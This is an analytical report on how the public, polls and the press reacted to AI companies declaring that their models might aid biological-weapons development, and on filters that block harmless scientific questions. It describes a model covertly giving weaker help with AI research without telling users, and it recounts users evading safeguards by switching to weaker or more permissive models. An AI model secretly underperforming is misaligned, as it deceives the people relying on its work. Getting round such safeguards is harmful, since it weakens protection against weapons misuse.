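Pollsters asked Americans about AI and biological weapons more than once in 2025 and 2026, but none of the polls discussed here asked whether people had heard of Anthropic's ASL-3 activation or OpenAI's High designations. Evidence of how people reacted to the declarations comes from much smaller groups, mainly people who joked about the declarations online and people whose questions the new safeguards blocked.

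### What the polls asked

The Bullfinch Group, a polling firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults online from 6 to 11 September 2025, about a month after OpenAI's declaration for GPT-5. The advocacy group Demand Progress published the results as *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). The pollsters asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave as examples blackmailing users and developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons. Of the respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure, with a margin of error of about two points.

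The 63% figure doesn't measure how many Americans fear AI bioweapons, because someone who worried only about blackmail would have answered yes, as would someone who thought a biological attack was possible but very unlikely. The question also didn't mention novices, safeguards or any company's warning, so the result can't show how many people saw a declaration as cause for alarm.

Demand Progress also asked respondents to choose between two positions on legal liability. Most (59%) said people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold companies liable, while 20% said Congress should protect companies from liability for unintended harm. Only the second option included the example of an AI helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon, which probably made respondents much less likely to choose it.

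On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on AI policy, asked 1,007 likely voters several questions that mentioned bioweapons. It published the wording in *AI Toplines* (2026) and its interpretation in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. The institute weighted the results to match the electorate and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points.

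| Poll | Question or choice that mentioned biological weapons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | Could AI be used dangerously, for example to develop weapons or blackmail users? | 63% yes, 17% no, 20% unsure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government testing of advanced models for national security risks | 59% support, 23% oppose, 18% unsure |
| Same | Government focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% review, 19% opportunity, 12% unsure |
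| Same | Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation of AI systems | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation, 14% unsure |
| Same | Mandatory guardrails, or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% guardrails, 21% ban, 13% unsure |
| Same | Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% support, 26% oppose, 19% unsure |

These questions were about policy, and each combined bioweapons with other dangers. For example, the guardrails were meant to stop AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control, so a voter who cared about only one of these dangers could not say so.

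It isn't clear that mentioning bioweapons increased support. The proposal for government testing named them and got 59% support, while a similar proposal for a formal safety review mentioned only "serious risks" and got 65%. The two questions differed in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that wording. To do that, the institute would have had to ask half its respondents the government testing question with bioweapons left out.

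Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support the government testing, by 65% to 56%, even though the Republican administration's AI czar, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering eight months earlier.

### What the polls left out

Other surveys covered a long list of AI risks but left out biological weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults from late September to early October 2025, listed no biological risks. In that survey, 61% said military surveillance and automated weapons were a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, more than for any other benefit listed.

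*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking. The researchers drew on internet searches and their own experience to list 16 common worries about AI. The list included armed drones and the possibility that AI systems might suffer, but not bioweapons. This suggests that AI-assisted biological attacks were not prominent in everyday talk about AI months after both companies' declarations, but the evidence is weak because the researchers chose what to include.

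Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told News From The States that most Americans have not noticed the issue. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with what the pollsters chose to ask about.

People may also think first of AI's benefits to biology. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas over the next ten years. Medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive effect than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. None of the 13 was about biological weapons. A forum post, *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, discusses a survey in which the public was optimistic that AI would strengthen biosecurity, while experts warned of engineered pandemics. The post suggests that the two groups may have understood "biosecurity and pandemic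 prevention" differently, with the public thinking of help with the next COVID-19 and experts thinking of someone creating such a pandemic.

### Did people know about the declarations?

The closest measure of awareness is a poll taken more than a year later on a different subject. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that, in a four-day poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. That news came after a researcher had left Anthropic over fears for humanity's survival. It was about AI in general, so people could have followed it closely without hearing of ASL-3.

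Product recognition gives a rough idea of how many people could have known about the declarations. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of 1,690 adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. About half of American adults therefore didn't recognise Claude's name 13 months after Anthropic had declared that the chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon, and few of them can have had a view on the declaration. Nearly everyone knew the product that OpenAI's warnings concerned, but that doesn't mean they had read its system card.

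The polls can't show whether the declarations changed anyone's mind either. Reuters reported that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society had risen from 36% to 39% in a month, the highest yet. But the question was first asked in March 2026, at least seven months after the 2025 declarations, so there is no figure from before them to compare. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, but didn't ask them about biological weapons.

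Trust probably affects how people take a warning. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It also found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The first concern covers a novice using a chatbot to make a weapon, but also a scammer using one to write emails. Someone who distrusts Anthropic may think its warning is an advertisement, or may believe the warning and doubt that the safeguards work.

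### Jokes about warning and selling

The theory that such warnings are advertisements was popular with people who joked about OpenAI's forecast in June 2025. Futurism, a technology news site, opened its story by saying that OpenAI "is bragging" that its coming models might be able to build brand-new bioweapons. Futurism took for granted that the forecast was a boast. It also overstated the forecast, which was mainly about known threats, though it later mentioned that OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke had qualified the warning.

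In one online forum, a commenter joked that their own upcoming AI models posed a higher risk of finding the lost Ark of the Covenant, which would make an army invincible, and urged everyone to invest. Another thought that companies talk about biological weapons because the phrase sounds advanced. A third summarized OpenAI's message as a warning that the model could enable biological weapons, followed by "anyway here it is", and called it marketing. The most popular of these comments had 15 upvotes, so they don't show how common this reaction was.

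The third joke was slightly unfair in June, because OpenAI was warning about models it had not yet released. It fitted July much better, when the company declared ChatGPT agent High and sold it to subscribers the same day. The companies can reasonably reply that the danger lies in the model without its safeguards, and that they were selling it with them. A company that warns about a model's danger on those terms isn't necessarily boasting about its power. But the strength of this reply depends on how well the safeguards work, and few of the people joking about OpenAI could test them.

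One person in the same thread didn't suspect a sales pitch but couldn't see why OpenAI was so concerned with biology when AI raised many other dangers, and wondered whether somebody there had a personal fear of disease. OpenAI's Boaz Barak said in July that one reason for the concern was that materials are less of an obstacle to making biological weapons than to making nuclear ones.

OpenAI planned to give the general public high-level information about biology while withholding details that a novice could misuse. Another commenter asked whether this meant people would need a premium subscription for help with bioweapons. OpenAI was not planning this, but it did intend to give some scientists more access than everyone else. By 2026, there were serious complaints about who should get that access and at what price.

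### When the filter stops the wrong person

The new safeguards also interrupted some users who were not asking about real biology. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's August 2025 post, Kaj Sotala described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The answer stopped in the middle of a sentence about "biological monitoring", and the chat closed. His setting included genetically engineered cat people, and he guessed that they had triggered the bioengineering filter.

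Sotala found this funny, but he had to guess at the reason. Another commenter said the safety filters must have ended the chat, because the model itself would have warned him first, and that users normally see only a notice of a possible usage policy violation. A novelist can start again, but a biologist who gets the same notice doesn't know whether to rephrase the question, apply for an exemption or give up.

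Mistakes of this kind are hard to avoid when almost everyone is innocent. Suppose people have a million conversations about biology in a day, and 20 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 1% of the rest will block 19 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. The company can truthfully say that it leaves 99% of harmless conversations alone, even though it blocks more than 500 of them for every dangerous one it stops.

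The filters' mistakes also affect some users more than others. A virologist's ordinary questions look much more like an attacker's than a student's questions about photosynthesis do, so the researchers who could gain most from a model are the most likely to lose access to it. Medical research is also where the public expects AI to do the most good, so blocking legitimate biology questions is a serious mistake even if the filters are necessary.

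### The two complaints about Claude Fable 5

These frustrations got more attention in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It was the first publicly available model of the Mythos class, which the company had previously considered too dangerous for general release. When filters flagged a request about biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic's system switched to a less powerful model and notified the user. This was gentler than cutting off the conversation, but a scientist paying for Anthropic's best model would get an older model's answer to a flagged request.

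Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, said before the release that the filters would block some harmless requests at first and that the company was working to improve them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the previous month, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". He did not say whether he meant the biology filters. His criticism is fairly credible because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his new employer's mistakes.

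The much louder protest was about hidden limits on help with advanced AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card revealed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with such work without telling the user. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called this "appalling". Anthropic apologised the day after the release. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company would keep the limits but make them visible.

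| | Biology filters | Limits on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to a flagged request | A less powerful model answered it | Fable 5 answered it, with its ability deliberately reduced |
| Did the user know? | Yes | No, until Anthropic changed the policy |
| Main complaint | Too many harmless requests flagged | Secrecy, and slowing down other people's research |
| Anthropic's response | Promised to make the filters more accurate | Apologised, made the limits visible and kept them |

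Limits on the model's help with AI development are easy to confuse with its biology filters. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped to lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected to the limits on AI development, which could affect biologists who build their own AI tools. He imagined the model telling people working on cancer, "Sorry, I can't help you." Quoted alone, that sounds like a complaint about the biology filters, but he went on to say that the model became "a bit dumb" at the AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's estimate that about 0.03% of traffic would be affected also covered only the limits on AI development, so it doesn't show how many biology questions were blocked.

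The hidden limits made people angrier for a good reason. Scientists who don't know that a weaker model answered may blame a bad result on the idea they are testing and abandon an approach that would have worked. If they knew, they could check the work, use a competitor's model or ask for an exemption.

The protest still affected how people saw Anthropic's warnings. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that what he called the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The hidden limits are not evidence of whether Claude can help a novice make a weapon. But the public has to take much of the evidence for a declaration on trust, and hiding one restriction makes a company's explanations of the others harder to believe.

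### Accepting the risk and objecting to the safeguards

In a 2026 online discussion, one person argued that the biological risk was ridiculously overblown and that governments should watch who orders specialised materials, especially synthetic genes. The same person pointed out Anthropic's caveat that it had adopted ASL-3 only as a precaution.

The reply came from someone who claimed to have taken part in Anthropic's internal bioweapons test of Claude Sonnet 3.7, in which the model had supposedly helped one non-expert enormously. The commenter thought that today's models had clearly passed the threshold, and that it would be easy to release something dangerous by accident and be unable to take it back, but also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both holding back useful medical research.

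The two had drawn opposite conclusions from Anthropic's published reports. The first suggested that their disagreement was over how much help counts as "meaningful", which the companies' thresholds do not specify.

The second commenter's position is consistent, because someone can believe that an unprotected model is dangerous and still object to a filter that stops the wrong people. Such a person might reasonably want a more accurate filter, a clear explanation of each refusal, or a way for qualified people to get past the filter.

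The companies have mostly offered exceptions for vetted users. Anthropic exempted some vetted organisations in 2025, and OpenAI has since made "trusted access" part of a broader plan that includes a model called GPT-Rosalind and a programme called Rosalind Biodefense. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* promises to advance capability and safety together. Trusted access can reduce the conflict between safety and research because the company can check who a person is and where they work, rather than guess from a conversation whether they are a virologist or an attacker.

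This also gives the company the power to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. The commenter who had worked on the Sonnet 3.7 test called both companies' procedures murky and said that access still depended, in effect, on how much a customer spent. If that is right, a large drug company will get access more easily than a university laboratory with the same expertise. This is only one person's account, but the companies could respond to it by publishing their criteria and the number of applicants they reject.

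The same person proposed borrowing the rules that biologists already follow. Laboratories work at standard biosafety levels, each with known requirements for equipment and procedures, and Anthropic based the idea of its AI Safety Levels on them. Under the proposal, anyone with access to a BSL-3 laboratory, which is equipped for dangerous pathogens, would have a clear and cheap way to get access to a model of matching ability if they took matching precautions with it.

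The idea is attractive because such a laboratory has already had to show that it can handle dangerous material, and the AI company would not be inventing the test. It would help computational biologists less because they may have no laboratory of their own, though they are well placed to benefit from a model. It would also need a check on individuals, since someone who works in a safe building may still have bad intentions.

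## Did later declarations still cause alarm?

Declarations alone rarely made headlines in 2026, though AI and biology still could. Developers kept announcing that their models might help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic eventually dropped much of the doubt it had expressed in 2025. The stories that got attention were about hacking, scientists who found chatbots' answers chilling, and researchers whose accounts Anthropic had banned.

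### Google and xAI make their own declarations

Google made its declaration about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, six days before GPT-5 came out. The model spends longer on hard problems, and Google offered it to AI Ultra subscribers.

Google's policy defines a level of CBRN ability at which a model could significantly help "a low-resourced actor" cause mass casualties, and it sets a lower alert threshold as an early warning. Google DeepMind said in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold. The company needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the full level, and it added safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had taken almost the same position on Claude Opus 4 in May.

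The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* mentioned the alert in its headline but confused the two levels. It reported that Deep Think "may have reached" the alert threshold, although Google said it had. It then said the model could significantly aid people in developing weapons of mass destruction, which Google had not yet established. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison picked out highlights from the same model card, including the training hardware and the maximum prompt length, but did not mention the alert (Willison, 2025).

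Larger outlets seem to have given the alert little attention. Deep Think had a limited audience, and a related model had just achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a more positive story.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and Fortune (2025) covered the omission. To explain why such reports matter, Fortune gave the example of tests showing that a model could help users create biological weapons. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, contained results of roughly that kind. The company's greatest concern was the model's "expert-level biology capabilities". On the virology troubleshooting test, two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%, compared with the best score of 43.8% that Ho and Berg had found two months earlier. The comparison is rough because xAI left out the questions with images.

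xAI added filters for biological and chemical weapons and concluded that Grok 4 posed a low overall risk. Unlike the other three companies, it expressed little doubt about the model's knowledge. It argued that high scores showed a greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". Reporters had often blurred that distinction when they covered OpenAI.

Stein-Perlman pointed out that by late August, four companies had made such statements in about three months. A fifth statement would have had trouble getting attention.

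### From a magazine exclusive to a product FAQ

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This is roughly the capability the company could not rule out for Opus 4. The second, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

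In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, as CB-1 but judged that it fell short of CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic stated directly that the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, had CB-1 capabilities, and again judged it to be below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

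These statements are stronger than the one in May 2025, when Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether its model needed ASL-3 protections. The company was now more worried about its models helping experts than about them helping novices. Yet the loudest argument over Fable 5 was about its hidden limits on AI research. The government did react strongly to the new models, but for a different reason. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to the models after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos.

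Even people who study system cards for a living were getting used to them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz said he would "gloss over" whatever had not changed much, because Anthropic had recently published very similar documents for three other models. He did not say that this included biology. Near the top, he mentioned a practical nuisance, which was that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions would get a user moved to an older model.

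By November 2026, Anthropic was also giving the warning to customers on a product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The page's "Frequently asked questions" said that such models' abilities in cybersecurity and biology were advanced enough for people to misuse them to create "cyberattacks or dangerous weapons". TIME had reported a similar warning as an exclusive in May 2025.

Other companies also made the subject a regular part of their model documentation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on CBRN alongside cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has one on biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Report*, a separate safety document for Gemini 3 Pro, also covers CBRN. Readers who expect such a section in every new document have less reason to treat it as news.

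| Date | Model | What the company declared | What it doubted or denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached the alert threshold for CBRN | Whether it had reached the full capability level |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | "Expert-level biology capabilities" | That the overall risk was more than low |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Treated as CB-1 | That they had reached CB-2, a "much less clear judgment" than before |
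| 6 August 2026 | OpenAI's updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Treated as High in biology and in cybersecurity | That either needed to be treated as Critical |
| Between June and November 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | Has CB-1 capabilities | That it had reached CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |

Companies also found more positive ways to talk about biological danger, after critics in 2025 had suspected them of advertising how dangerous their models were. In July 2026 Google DeepMind announced a programme to help governments and researchers prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) described this as a bet that the models that could create new biological risks could also help prevent them. xAI advertised Grok 4.6 as the strongest model tested at refusing disguised and hazardous biological tasks while still completing ordinary ones.

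Specialists stayed interested but moved on to harder questions. A LessWrong post, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, noted that Anthropic was adding protections both for the threshold its models had met and for the one they had not. It proposed warning levels between the two, based on how far a model removes the practical obstacles to making a weapon. Google's alert threshold is already a simple version of this idea. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for Anthropic's CB-2 decision and pointed out the company's dependence on labor-intensive tests. Though careful, the review said Anthropic had concluded that Mythos "was unable" to replace the necessary expertise, and left out the qualifier "some uncertainty".

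### What a routine declaration looks like

OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, nearly a year after it launched GPT-5. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI said it was treating both new models, Sol and Luna, as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. It noted that the earlier GPT-5.6 models had the same designations, and it kept the same safeguards.

OpenAI reported that both models passed three of the four biology tests for High, and it counted neither of the two tests it ran for Critical as passed. It did not repeat its 2025 caveat about lacking "definitive evidence".

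| Test | Threshold | Score needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | High | 31% | Both models above |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | High | 54% | Both below; Sol scored 44% |
| Tacit knowledge, in multiple-choice questions | High | 80% | Both above, counting refusals as correct; Luna scored 83% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | High | 36.4% | Both above |
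| Predicting which proteins will bind | Critical | 30% | Sol below |
| Designing DNA that binds to certain proteins | Critical | Beat a free design tool 90% of the time | Sol below |
| Predicting how well variants of a virus's shell will package | Critical | 0.600 | Not run; the July version of Sol scored 0.529 |

OpenAI skipped the last of the three Critical tests because it was using a majority rule. The first two results were already below the threshold, so the third could not change the decision.

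This declaration is easier to check than those from 2025. Reed and colleagues had complained that companies never said what result would prove their conclusions wrong, but OpenAI now gave a required score for each test and a rule for combining some of them. However, all four High tests only ask questions about laboratory work, so the evidence still has the weakness that Ho and Berg described in 2025.

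The declaration also covered more of what people used every day. In August 2025 OpenAI had named only gpt-5-thinking as High. This time it treated both models in the update as High, including the new default model for free users' everyday chats.

But it contained little news for reporters. The designation and the safeguards were unchanged, and OpenAI said so in one paragraph of a long document. A journalist looking for something new would probably have chosen the tests of how the models treat teenagers, which OpenAI was publishing for the first time.

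### Hacking becomes the bigger story

In December 2025 OpenAI warned Axios again about unreleased models, this time about cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* closely resembled its biology story from June. OpenAI again expected a High designation but gave no date, and Axios again interviewed an OpenAI employee and replaced "capability" with "risk". OpenAI had actually said it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High.

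The new warning came with clearer evidence of a trend. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August, and a later model scored 76% in November. Fouad Matin of OpenAI said he was mainly concerned about how long models could now work without stopping, though he thought any defended system would catch the resulting brute-force attacks "pretty easily".

Axios reminded readers of the June warning about bioweapons and added that ChatGPT agent "did indeed rate 'high'" a month later. It left out OpenAI's caveat, which made the warning sound like a prediction that had come true.

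The next first-of-its-kind declaration, in 2026, was about cybersecurity. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Anthropic had said nearly the same about biology in May 2025, but the words "last night" made OpenAI's statement sound more urgent. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra as its first model classified as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opens with this classification. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also led with it, and called it a "significant escalation".

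In December Axios had described Critical, the highest designation, as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. Nine months later OpenAI was selling a Critical model with stronger protections. Selling it does not in itself break the company's policy, which required a halt only until OpenAI had worked out adequate safeguards. But it may make the next Critical designation less frightening, as releasing High models did for the High designation in biology.

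### Scientists describe what chatbots told them

A New York Times article brought biological risk from AI back into the news in April 2026, although it reported no new declaration. According to SFist, biosecurity experts who test products for AI companies told the Times that several chatbots had given them detailed and worrying answers about turning pathogens into weapons. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said one had answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", and that he found this chilling. He thought the safeguards the company added afterwards were insufficient.

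Reporters covering the 2025 declarations had mostly quoted the companies. The Times quoted independent specialists describing their own conversations with chatbots, which are easier for a reader to picture than "High capability". Their accounts are weaker evidence of how often a chatbot gives the kind of answers they described, or of whether a novice could act on them. Other experts said an attack would still require significant expertise.

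Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. This was an awkward reply from companies that had declared their models potentially dangerous, and OpenAI's Boaz Barak had rejected a similar argument in July 2025. The reply is compatible with the declarations if the answers were harmless, since a model can be capable of dangerous help without giving it in every conversation. Still, a reader who heard both could reasonably wonder why the companies' statements to the newspaper were more reassuring than their system cards.

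### What Anthropic reported in September 2026

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covered biology as well as hacking, scams, surveillance and other abuses. It described five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published such evidence before.

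| Work | What Anthropic saw | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute | Blocked the request |
| Bird flu | Thousands of messages over several weeks, planning research on how the virus adapts to mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
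| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Venoms | A researcher built a collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them, with a stated medical purpose | Mostly did not intervene |
| Toxins | A researcher redesigned toxins and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

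The chikungunya and bird flu cases involved *gain-of-function* research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Scientists can use it to prepare for a natural outbreak, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous. In all five cases, someone had also got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain regions or tried to hide the purpose of the work.

Anthropic did not know whether any of the researchers wanted to make a weapon. It described them as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers were interested in using Claude for work that could be used for science or for weapons, and "not of the imminence of biological threats". It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

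Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, since exposing innocent scientists could hurt them. But without the names, outsiders cannot check whether the cases were as suspicious as the company thought. Breaking a regional ban is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because a scientist who only wants a better chatbot might also break one.

Anthropic also had something to gain, because it argued that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities was through programmes for trusted users, which it was already developing. But a company that only wanted to look good would probably not have disclosed that three of the five projects went ahead largely or entirely unblocked. Anthropic also disclosed that after it banned the platform that had carried the chikungunya request, the operator was back within days and modified the platform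 to send biology questions to more permissive models, with Claude writing much of the code.

### How reporters framed the cases

The Associated Press opened its story, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (ABC News, 2026), by saying that Anthropic had blocked "bad actors". That fairly described the hackers and spies elsewhere in Anthropic's document, but the company had not described the biologists that way. Later in the story, the AP explained that the chikungunya research could also lead to vaccines. It also mentioned Anthropic's planned stock market flotation and the resignation two days earlier of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who thought AI companies were not acting responsibly.

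CNN's headline was more cautious, referring to "possible attempts". McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, also reported that Anthropic was unsure of the researchers' intentions. But she described all of the roughly 35 research efforts as potentially concerning, when Anthropic had called most of them ordinary. She then quoted a line from Anthropic's section on hacking, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In a story about bioweapons, that line could easily give the impression that amateurs were now making them.

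Axios connected the cases to that week's argument about human extinction. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) opened with "dire warnings" about AI destroying humanity and said these were drawing attention back to dangerous biological experiments. Of the three, Axios had the most dramatic opening and was the only one to quote Anthropic's statement that it was not describing an imminent threat. It cited a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or would within two to three years. It also quoted Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University, who wanted outside review of the most powerful models.

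Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, had told The New York Times, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* still called the cases "potential plots" in its first sentence. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, went further and described "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Weber may know more about such programmes than Anthropic does, but the published cases do not establish that these scientists belonged to one.

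Some outlets removed the uncertainty. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used Anthropic's models "to develop biological weapons". FOX Business's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* kept the word "possible" but added "Iran-linked cases" to the same headline, although Anthropic had not named any country in the biology cases. The Iranian cases Anthropic described involved surveillance and malware.

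Reporters treated the caveats much as they had in 2025, but this time there was far more coverage. Volz suggested that biological misuse had received less attention than cyberattacks or uncontrollable AI partly because earlier examples had generally come from research settings. Anthropic's new examples were real cases involving people, a military institute and banned accounts. The timing also helped, because Coxon's resignation had already put AI danger in the news that week.

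The cases also revived the complaint that the public depends on companies' goodwill. Common Dreams quoted Representative Greg Casar as saying "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Transformer had made the same point about ChatGPT agent 14 months earlier.

### Did the misuse cases change how people saw the 2025 declarations?

There is little sign that later declarations still caused alarm. The AP, CNN and New York Times stories did not mention ASL-3 or Anthropic's declaration about Opus 4. The cases also do not show that the declaration was right about the danger, because it concerned novices and the cases involved trained scientists.

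Anthropic wrote in its document that tests had clearly shown Opus 4 to be well below the level at which it could meaningfully help "a sophisticated user" with dangerous biological research. Both this and the company's May 2025 declaration can be true, because the declaration was about novices, who can benefit from help that is useless to an expert. The sentence could still make the declaration look like a false alarm. The AP quoted it in full, but Volz left out the sophisticated user, reporting that the older models were "not yet able to meaningfully assist in conducting dangerous biological research", which seems to contradict the declaration.

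The bird flu case, which concerns the safeguards, has the most direct connection to 2025. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher away from its stronger models, which is some evidence that the protections can work. The researcher turned first to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had left at ASL-2 despite its borderline virology scores. Anthropic estimated that Sonnet 4 and a later small model had provided mainly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies. If that estimate is right, leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 did little harm in this case, but only Anthropic has seen the conversations.
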